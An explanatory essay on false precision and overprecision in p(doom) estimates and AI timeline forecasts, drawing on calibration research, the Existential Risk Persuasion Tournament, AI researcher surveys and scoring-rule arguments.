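# False precision in p(doom) estimates and AI timeline forecasts

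## What is false precision, and how is it measured?

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence supports. The idea comes from measurement. A ruler marked in millimetres can show that a table is 1,204 mm long, give or take half a millimetre. Reporting the length as 1,204.37 mm adds two digits that the ruler cannot measure. Scientists avoid this by keeping only significant figures, the digits that the measurement supports, and readers take the last digit as accurate to within half a unit.

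This convention can change which of two answers looks better. *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011) gives the example of two guesses at the height of Mount Everest, which it takes to be 8,844.43 metres. One person guesses 9 km and another guesses 8,925 metres. The second guess is closer. But under the half-unit rule, 8,925 metres means between 8,924.5 and 8,925.5 metres, a range that misses the actual height by about 80 metres, while 9 km means between 8.5 and 9.5 km, which includes it.

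Critics say that two figures in the debate over advanced AI are falsely precise. One is p(doom), a person's probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People differ on what counts as doom and on the time limit, but they usually give a single percentage. The other is the median date for some milestone, such as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. For one forecaster, the median is the date by which she gives the event a 50% chance. For a group, it is the middle of the members' answers. Both figures report people's judgments rather than an instrument's readings, so the rule that a measurement should be no more exact than its instrument does not apply directly. Assessing whether the figures are too precise requires some other test of how much exactness a judgment can support.

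### Digits, ranges and sampling error

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen AI researchers each name the year by which they expect a milestone, and their answers average 2046.3. The average can be printed to a decimal place however uncertain the researchers are. Each researcher could also give a range for the true date, such as 2030 to 2090. That range may be too narrow or too wide regardless of how many digits its endpoints have.

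Sampling error is the difference that chance creates between this sample's average and the whole field's average. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 years, the standard error of the average is 20 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.6 years, and a pollster would report a margin of about 1.2 years either way. Readers can easily mistake that margin for the uncertainty about AI itself. Surveying four times as many people would halve the margin without revealing anything about when the milestone will arrive. The same is true of real surveys, including those of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues.

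### Overprecision

Psychologists have mostly studied the ranges people give. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) separates three kinds of overconfidence that earlier research had lumped together. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three is overestimating her performance. One who thinks he came top when half the class beat him is overplacing himself. Overprecision is being too sure that one's judgment is accurate. It doesn't require a high opinion of oneself, since a student can be too certain of having done badly. It also differs from false precision. Someone who says "17.3%" but admits that tomorrow's answer might be 30% shows false precision without overprecision, and someone who is unreasonably sure of a round number shows the reverse.

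In the usual test, people give 90% intervals, ranges they think have a 90% chance of containing the true value, for questions such as the length of the Nile. Suppose a person answers ten unrelated questions and five of the intervals contain the truth. A well-calibrated person, whose stated confidence matches their share of hits, would average nine. They would score five or fewer by bad luck only about once in 600 tests, but eight or fewer about one time in four, so a score of eight would be little evidence of poor calibration. If errors follow a normal distribution, a person whose intervals contain the truth half the time would need to make them about 2.4 times as wide to reach 90%.

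Five out of ten is close to what people score. Moore and Healy report that in earlier studies, 90% intervals typically contained the right answer less than 50% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa described the classic experiments in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (circulated as a draft from 1969, published in 1982). Most of their subjects were Harvard business students who already knew some decision analysis. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) tabulates the results. One group set limits that should have missed the truth 2% of the time, and missed it 46% of the time. Another group set limits that should have missed only 0.2% of the time, and still missed 40% of the time. Two later groups answered ten questions, received a detailed report on their errors, were urged to spread their extreme values, and then answered ten more.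 Their miss rate at the 2% level fell from 39% to 23%.

*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (Gelman, 2025) points out that people told to widen their ranges may already have allowed for the bias, and could now overshoot. Gelman proposes writing down the instinctive range first and then stretching it by a fixed factor, about 1.5 for a 50% interval. That factor assumes that errors follow a normal curve, but results from *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) suggest that this assumption gives too small a factor for wider intervals. In that study, 43 people gave 95% intervals for 42 general-knowledge questions, and the intervals contained the true answer 43% of the time. On a normal curve, stretching the intervals by a factor of about 3.5 would have raised this to 95%. The median respondent needed a factor of 17,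 and the best needed 5, because some errors were enormous. In 5.5% of cases, the midpoint of the interval missed the true answer by more than ten times the interval's width.

Expertise alone does not seem to prevent this. Yaniv and Foster cite a study of business managers who gave 90% intervals for quantities in their own industries. Those intervals contained the true value between 38% and 58% of the time. The experts' estimates may still have been closer to the truth than lay people's, because narrower ranges around better estimates can produce the same hit rate. Some weather forecasters have done better. In two experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, forecasters set ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time, and they missed 27% and 21%, though forecasters in another study did badly. The forecasters in the two experiments had spent years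 attaching probabilities to forecasts and seeing the result the next day. Nobody who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI has had that kind of practice with similar questions.

People can give poor ranges even when they have good data. In one experiment from the same review, each question came with a long historical record, such as eight years of quarterly consumer prices. For 11 of the 14 questions, the range from the historical minimum to the maximum contained the correct answer. Subjects' own ranges were supposed to miss the answer 2% of the time but missed it 42% of the time, apparently because subjects trusted their own ideas over the record.

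### How far the question creates the effect

The size of these failures depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question. Lichtenstein and colleagues report a comparison by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, with only seven to nine people in each group. One group chose its own ranges, which were supposed to miss the true value 2% of the time but missed it 34% of the time. Another group was given values and estimated the probability that the true quantity was higher (for example, the probability that Canada has more than 25 million people). The ranges implied by those estimates missed only 5% of the time.

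Most interval studies do not reward honest intervals, as one participant notes in the discussion beneath the LessWrong post *The case for overconfidence is overstated*. Paying for hits would not help, because it would only encourage people to give huge ranges. Moore and Healy's experiment avoided this problem by having 82 students spread 100% of probability over the eleven possible scores on a ten-question quiz, and paying them by a formula under which honest probabilities earned the most. For each estimate, the researchers then took the range of scores whose total probability came closest to 90%. These ranges carried 90.5% confidence on average but contained the actual score 73.1% of the time. The hit rate was 55.1% before the students had seen the quiz and 85.6% just after they had taken it. Overprecision was therefore smaller under this better method but still present, and it was greatest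 when the students knew least. Hu and Simmons (2019) describe full distributions of this kind as a promising recent remedy for overprecision.

In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore measured overconfidence without asking people how confident they were. They penalized guesses that were too high or too low and measured how far people shifted their estimates to avoid the penalty. People shifted less than they should have, given what they actually knew. However, *Wide of the Mark* reports that when people judge chance events with known odds, their distributions are too wide. This counts against any theory that people draw every range too narrow, but it offers less reassurance to AI forecasters, who have no known odds to work from.

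Respondents may not be trying to hit 90%, since listeners want answers that are informative as well as correct. Yaniv and Foster argue in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) that people trade one off against the other. In one of their studies, participants were shown two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries, "140–150" and "50–300", and knew the right answer was 159. About 90% preferred the narrow range, although it was wrong. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, also dispute that a guess should always aim for a high chance of being correct.

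The 1997 experiments fit this account fairly well. Yaniv and Foster asked for ranges in three ways, only one of which mentioned 95% confidence, and that instruction did not produce wider ranges than the others. But each person's errors tended to be larger when their ranges were wider, with an average correlation of 0.76 in the group that gave 95% intervals. Such a range may be a useful guide to the likely size of the error, even if nobody should take its percentage literally.

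Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with little knowledge often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, to say something informative, and that a "don't know" option could relieve the pressure to do so. Someone pressed for a p(doom) in an interview is in a similar position, because interviewers rarely accept "I don't know" as an answer.

### What extra digits signal

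Welsh and colleagues tested whether people's unrounded answers are more accurate than their rounded ones. Forty people read 40 facts, each with a four-digit number that did not end in zero, and then answered questions on 20 of them. They rounded slightly more than half of their answers. A typical participant's unrounded answers were somewhat more accurate than the rounded ones (an average rank correlation of 0.22), and participants reported more confidence in them (0.42). The link between unrounded answers and accuracy weakened but remained after the researchers controlled for stated confidence.

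Seven participants never rounded. Their average error was 23.3%, against 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues suspect that they typed meaningless final digits when they were unsure. The group is small, but the result suggests that a digit is informative only in light of the forecaster's rounding habits. A forecaster who says 10% on some questions and 12% on others may be drawing a distinction, while one who always gives a decimal place may not be.

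Rounding also affects the measurement of overprecision. Welsh and colleagues reanalyzed 80% intervals from 123 petroleum professionals, only 42% of which contained the true value. Nearly all the endpoints were round numbers. When they read "100 to 500" as "roughly 100 to roughly 500" and added half a unit at each end, the share containing the true value rose to 51%. On this reading, about a quarter of the shortfall came from taking round numbers too literally.

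Forecasters also worry about how listeners interpret digits, which the experiment did not test. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan within the year. A listener could think the figure is accurate to the nearest percent when the forecaster made it up on the spot, and "10%" or "pretty unlikely" feels easier to defend.

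### Uncertainty about an event and uncertainty about a probability

"Accurate to the nearest percent" has a less clear meaning for a probability than for a length. The interval test applies directly to dates. If a forecaster gives 2030 to 2060 as a 90% interval for a well-defined milestone, an arrival in 2034 is a hit and one in 2071 is a miss. A forecaster who thinks the milestone may never arrive has to state that chance separately. One miss proves little, since one in ten 90% intervals should miss, so the test needs many different milestones. Forecasts of the same milestone from a thousand researchers are not a substitute, because a single surprise could make most of them wrong together.

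A probability estimate for a yes-or-no event, such as a 12% chance of catastrophe, can't be checked against a correct probability, because we only observe whether the event happens. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.7 to a statement. If the statement turns out false, the forecast may still have been good. But if the forecaster assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is badly wrong with the forecasts. A single p(doom) figure is like the forecast for one statement, so the outcome alone can't show whether it was a good estimate.

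A p(doom) estimate of 10% already expresses uncertainty about what will happen, so a critic has to object to the probability itself, not just point out that the future of AI is uncertain. The critic can argue that the figure rests on no good evidence or model, that its finer digits add nothing, or that it is unstable, meaning that a little more information could change it a lot. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads and a 50% chance that a foreign parliament passes a bill they have barely heard of. An hour of reading would not change the first figure but could move the second to 10% or 90%.

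The complaint about digits is the easiest to test, given enough forecasts. The standard tool is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. (Brier's original formula adds the squared gap for the opposite outcome as well, which doubles these numbers.) Researchers can test whether fine digits matter by rounding a set of forecasts and checking whether the average score gets worse, as they have done with geopolitical forecasts.

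Suppose that events to which a forecaster gives a 12% chance happen 12% of the time. Rounding those forecasts to 10% would worsen the average Brier score by only 0.02², or 0.0004, and it would take roughly 4,000 independent events for that gap to reach two standard errors. A p(doom) figure concerns one event, so any such evidence about its last digit has to come from the forecaster's record on other questions.

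## Can anyone know p(doom) to the nearest percent?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no forecaster's record on other questions can support a p(doom) figure. The two Princeton computer scientists object to governments acting on these figures, though they accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise and agree that a one-off event can have a probability. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, should be able to explain its reasons to the companies it harms, so the forecaster behind the policy must be able to explain the number, which they think no forecaster can do. They say policymakers end up with the same vague fears that experts had converted into "pseudo-precise numbers".

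### Data, theory and track record

People usually estimate a risk by counting past cases. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its choice of comparison group, or reference class, might change the estimate by about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find only poor comparisons, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

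Even a large dataset can give a meaningless figure when the event lies far outside it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal starts with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span about three powers of ten, and the extension adds seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve could make the answer 1,000 times smaller.

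A tested theory can sometimes bridge such a gap. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they use the relationship between impact energy and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that a human-level system needs roughly as much computation as a brain. That assumption is far less certain, and it doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control of the system.

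A listener might still trust the judgment of a forecaster with a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it.

Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, answers that people already forecast important events with no clear reference class. Hickman worked at the time for Metaculus, a forecasting website that had asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The site's combined forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary was divided. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a fair example of useful judgment without a tidy dataset. But it offers little support for a forecast of extinction by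 2100, because it is a single question that resolved within weeks, and forecasters could revise their answers as news arrived.

### Could a record expose an inflated risk?

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better track record. Narayanan and Kapoor say the better record is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate. The first forecaster could be slightly more accurate on everyday questions and still overstate rare risks by a factor of 10,000.

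Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the exact probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. F is better, but the two differ on only about one question in 100. Under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better score. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, each would need about a hundred million.

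The calculation compares G's disadvantage with luck. G's floor is ε, here 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the questions fall below the floor, and on those G loses an average of order ε under the logarithmic score or ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, the loss is of order ε² or ε³. Luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so the noise in an average of N scores is about √(0.1/N). For the noise to be smaller than G's disadvantage, N must be of order 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

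These huge numbers also depend on the assumption that F and G forecast *different* events. Most of the noise then comes from one of them having an easier or luckier set. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they call this kind of overestimation empirically undetectable.

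Researchers can test how accurately people estimate small probabilities. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes one approach in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People estimate the chance of death by lightning or a falling fridge, and researchers compare their answers with the known rates. This could identify forecasters who routinely overestimate small risks. But someone could be accurate about lightning and still be wrong about AI by a factor of 1,000, so the lack of a reference class remains a problem.

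Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules encourage high figures. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, while the penalty for overestimating a rare risk is very small. As they acknowledge in a footnote, a forecaster with a range of estimates gets the best expected score by reporting the mean. If two models seem equally plausible, and one gives a 10% risk while the other gives a one-in-a-million risk, the mean is about 5%. It is debatable whether this counts as inflation, since 5% is also the right figure for deciding how much to spend on protection.

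### What happened when forecasters argued it out

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest attempt to get careful numbers, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 specialists in AI and other global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, where most questions resolved within months. Participants forecast privately, then argued in teams. The organizers paid for explanations that teammates found useful. Because nobody can score an extinction forecast, they also rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. They knew the method had limits. Three months before the start, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly.

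The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more, so even the middle half of their estimates spanned a factor of 48. With a spread that wide, the difference between 3% and 4% means very little.

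AI experts started with a median of 6% and superforecasters with 0.5%. After months of argument, the gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, since they faced little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run.

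In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people, roughly half of them worried about the risk and half sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the two sides came to understand each other's arguments well. Their estimates still barely changed. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030, but the answer to even the best one would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

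The same two groups were much closer when the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and counted outcomes such as the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. Anyone who quotes a p(doom) to the nearest percent without a deadline and a definition has left out details that can change the figure by far more than a percentage point.

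A survey from February 2026 shows how this can mislead. It polled 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. Their median was 25%, about eight times that of the XPT's AI experts, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%, and respondents disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. Another would not count a future run by AI if human preferences still shaped it. The respondents had also chosen to work on these risks, mostly because they already thought them serious. In a 2022 survey of the wider field of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Nobody can tell from the 25% how much of the difference from the XPT comes from the wording, the choice of people or three years of AI progress.

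### Do better forecasters give a different p(doom)?

Hickman hopes that results on shorter-term questions will show whom to trust. She argues that someone who keeps being surprised by AI progress deserves less trust when they dismiss the risk. The XPT allows an early test of this idea because 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports the results.

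Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%.

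The results so far give no good reason to favour the experts' p(doom) of 3% over 0.38%, or the reverse. Predicting that AI will become capable is different from predicting that it will kill everyone, and four related surprises are a small sample. Across individual participants, the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero. The resolved questions also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. The next large batch of questions will not resolve until 2030.

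### Two percent, or one in 30 million

People's estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked, which is a reason not to take the digits literally. In a public survey run alongside the XPT, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then showed the same sample about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

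This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question rather than its content. It doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. titotal attributes it to anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever numbers come to mind first. The rare examples could have pulled people's estimates down, but percentages could equally have pulled them up, since everyday percentages mostly run from 1 to 100. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the examples because both changed together. In the discussion beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader proposed fixing this by giving some people percentages with rare examples and others "1 in X" with common ones.

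When Karger's team removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and picked whichever number seemed to express that. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, may have done something similar when she described herself as an optimist about AI and gave a p(doom) of about 15%.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect because most experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect 10,000 times weaker than the public's would still change an answer by a factor of 60.

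### How multiplication creates digits

Many forecasters reach a p(doom) by breaking catastrophe into steps, such as "someone builds superintelligent AI" and "people fail to control it", and multiplying the probabilities. Five steps at 80% each give 0.8⁵, or 32.768%. Those five digits come from multiplying round guesses. The answer would be 17% at 70% per step and 59% at 90%.

Those extremes require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. If each step were equally likely to be 70% or 90%, independently of the others, the product would fall between about 28% and 36% in 20 of the 32 possible combinations. But one person's errors are unlikely to be independent. XPT participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that a person's general outlook affects many of their estimates.

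The steps can also depend on each other. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which gives 1.6% when multiplied together. But a candidate who survives three stages has shown unusual strength, so the chance of surviving the fourth should rise. Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low.

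One forecaster published a p(doom) of 17.42% in 2026, and its digits came from multiplying and averaging estimates. The forecaster listed 11 claims that would each rule out doom if true, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", estimated how likely each was to be false, and multiplied those probabilities to get 42.22%. Superforecasters had given a median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median and 40% to the forecaster's own figure produced 17.42%.

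A year earlier, the same person had estimated 3.38%. New evidence explains only a small part of the rise, since the product of the 11 steps had gone from 37.5% to 42.22%. The earlier version had then cut the 37.5% to less than a tenth of its size, for reasons that included the long history of failed doomsday predictions and the apparent calm of AI developers and officials. The forecaster came to think this method was a mistake. With the same correction, the new product would have given about 4%.

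The 60% weight matters just as much. The forecaster calls it largely arbitrary and had earlier favoured 80%, which would have given about 9%. Averaging the two figures as log odds, a common alternative for combining probabilities, would have given about 5%. The forecaster also admits to wide error bars, so this is a clear case of false precision without overprecision. *p(doom)* (Marcus, 2023) reports that Katja Grace was similarly frank after a long calculation of her own, telling an audience that her answer was 19% but that she might change it the next day.

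### Acting without a good number

Hickman argues that policymakers still gain from rough probabilities, because numbers make beliefs easier to compare and check. She imagines one person who puts the AI risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, while the second expects such an attack. If it happened, the first might move to one in 1,000 and the second to 10.2%.

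Her example contains a mistake that supports her case. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-1,000 risk, already contributes one in 100,000 to the total, so the first person's original figure of one in a million should have been at least ten times higher. If that person had said only "extremely unlikely" at each stage, nobody could have spotted the inconsistency. But spotting it only requires estimates to the right power of ten, not to the nearest percent.

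Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that extinction is near, objects to dismissing the figures for a different reason. He argues that a danger isn't small just because people can't estimate it, and that nobody would ignore engineered pathogens because their probability is hard to calculate. This is right, but ignorance doesn't make a danger large either. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, to be humble, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

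Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI development. A reader commented on their essay that, given the uncertainty, policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor are vulnerable to this objection because they also say that restrictions would probably *increase* existential risk, which is itself a forecast with no better reference class than the forecasts they reject.

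In a comment on Marcus's essay, Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student working on how to estimate these risks, describes a method in which a policymaker first asks at what probability their decision would change. If the decision would be the same anywhere between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, refining the estimate is a waste of effort. If the decision changes at 1%, the estimates of the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts fall on opposite sides of that threshold, and another decimal place from either group would not help.

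## What does a median from an AI expert survey tell us?

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. From the answers, they calculated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The opinions were already two years old when the paper appeared in a journal in October 2025.

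### How thousands of answers became one year

The HLMI question had 1,714 usable answers, each with three pairs of a year and a probability. One person might give a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its cumulative curve rises smoothly from zero towards 100%, with one adjustable number for its shape and another for its timescale. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't match all three points exactly, but it can come close. For the person in this example, one good fit reaches 10% after 4.8 years, 50% after 19.5 and 90% after 51.6.

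The researchers then averaged the respondents' curves year by year. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Its median is therefore 2047, which can differ from the year when the middle respondent's own curve reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents give HLMI a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance of arriving by 2047. Their average is 50%, although two of the three think it probably won't have arrived by then. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047.

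The 95% confidence band around the averaged curve in the paper's chart is narrower than the one from the team's 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues warn that this comes from the larger sample and doesn't mean that researchers' predictions had converged. In 2022, 461 people answered the HLMI question, and the increase to 1,714 would by itself narrow the band by almost half. The band measures sampling error and doesn't include the uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive.

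### What moves the date

The same research team has produced very different years by changing the question or asking again later.

| Question | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023, both formats combined | 2047 |
| HLMI, 2023, respondents asked for years | 2040 |
| HLMI, 2023, respondents asked for probabilities | 2057 |
| HLMI, 2022 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor, 2023 | 2116 |
| Full automation of labor, 2022 | 2164 |

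Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI by set dates. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern. The published date is 24 years away because the researchers split the sample about evenly between the formats and combined the results. That is reasonable when there is no good reason to prefer either format, but a team that had used only one would have reported 2040 or 2057, with a similarly narrow confidence band.

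The gap was even larger for the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), which asked when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI, but respondents' combined forecast put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps this made them think about the hardest cases. Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question, but it is hard to believe that this explains a gap of seven decades.

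The HLMI date also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. Chance is unlikely to explain the shift. The addition of four publication venues is also unlikely to explain it, since researchers from the two original venues gave much the same answers in 2023 as the full sample. Opinion had changed, during a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Anyone who had planned around 2060 would have had to revise the plan within 14 months. The 2047 date fairly describes the survey's average in October 2023, but as a forecast it isn't accurate even to the nearest decade.

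Timeline models, which calculate a date from explicit assumptions, also give widely different dates. Grace and colleagues list a median of 2052 from the biological anchors model, which estimates the computing power needed by comparison with living things, and 2064 from a model based on emulating a whole brain. Two others give dates after 2100, and one based on counting research insights gives a date after 3000. The dates may differ partly because the models forecast different events, such as general AI or AI that transforms the economy. Even so, a model can give its median to the month, although choosing a different model can change the date by more than 900 years. Forecasts based mainly on judgment are closer together but also change over time. The Metaculus median went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

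### The 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome

The survey's risk figures look much steadier than its dates. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the same as in 2016 and 2022. Each respondent also received one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% both for the question with no time limit and for the one limited to the next 100 years. It was 10% for the question about such a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI.

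The *FAQ* written by Grace for AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, argues that these answers are consistent. If the median researcher gives 5% for the next century, the figure for all time must be at least as high. The result also does not seem to depend on worried people being more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

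The 10% figure is less of a problem for this argument than it first appears, because the two groups were closer than their medians suggest. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median was twice as high. But 51% of respondents gave at least 10% on the loss-of-control question, against 47% on the broader one, a difference within the range of ordinary sampling error. People tend to answer 5% or 10% and seldom 7%, so a small difference in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

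Round answers can also keep the median unchanged when opinions shift. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave 5% or more, so about a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and probably most of those gave exactly 5%. The median would have dropped below 5% only if another 8% of respondents had moved below that level. Its stability since 2016 is therefore weaker evidence of settled opinion than it seems.

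The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome is 9%, higher than the median of 5%, because a minority of respondents gave large probabilities. The mean is the probability someone would hold, on average, if they adopted the view of a randomly chosen respondent. The median is the better figure for what a typical researcher thinks.

Respondents who answered "5%" may have meant only "very unlikely". In the public survey alongside the XPT, a new answer format with examples of rare events lowered the median 600,000-fold. AI Impacts replies that a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and that many respondents gave much larger numbers. This is a good reply, but all four questions in AI Impacts' survey asked for percentages, so their agreement can't show how people would have answered in a "1-in-X" format. AI Impacts also concedes that nobody knows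 how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and some respondents wrote in other disasters, so a headline about a "5% chance of extinction" is more specific than the survey result.

### Medians with conditions attached

The Forecasting Research Institute began a more recent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. On many questions, each expert gives a 25th and 75th percentile as well as a median, which makes it possible to separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Across the first three surveys, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement for 51%, so a chart of only the experts' medians would leave out about half of the variation.

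In April and May 2026, the panel forecast whether and when more than half of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

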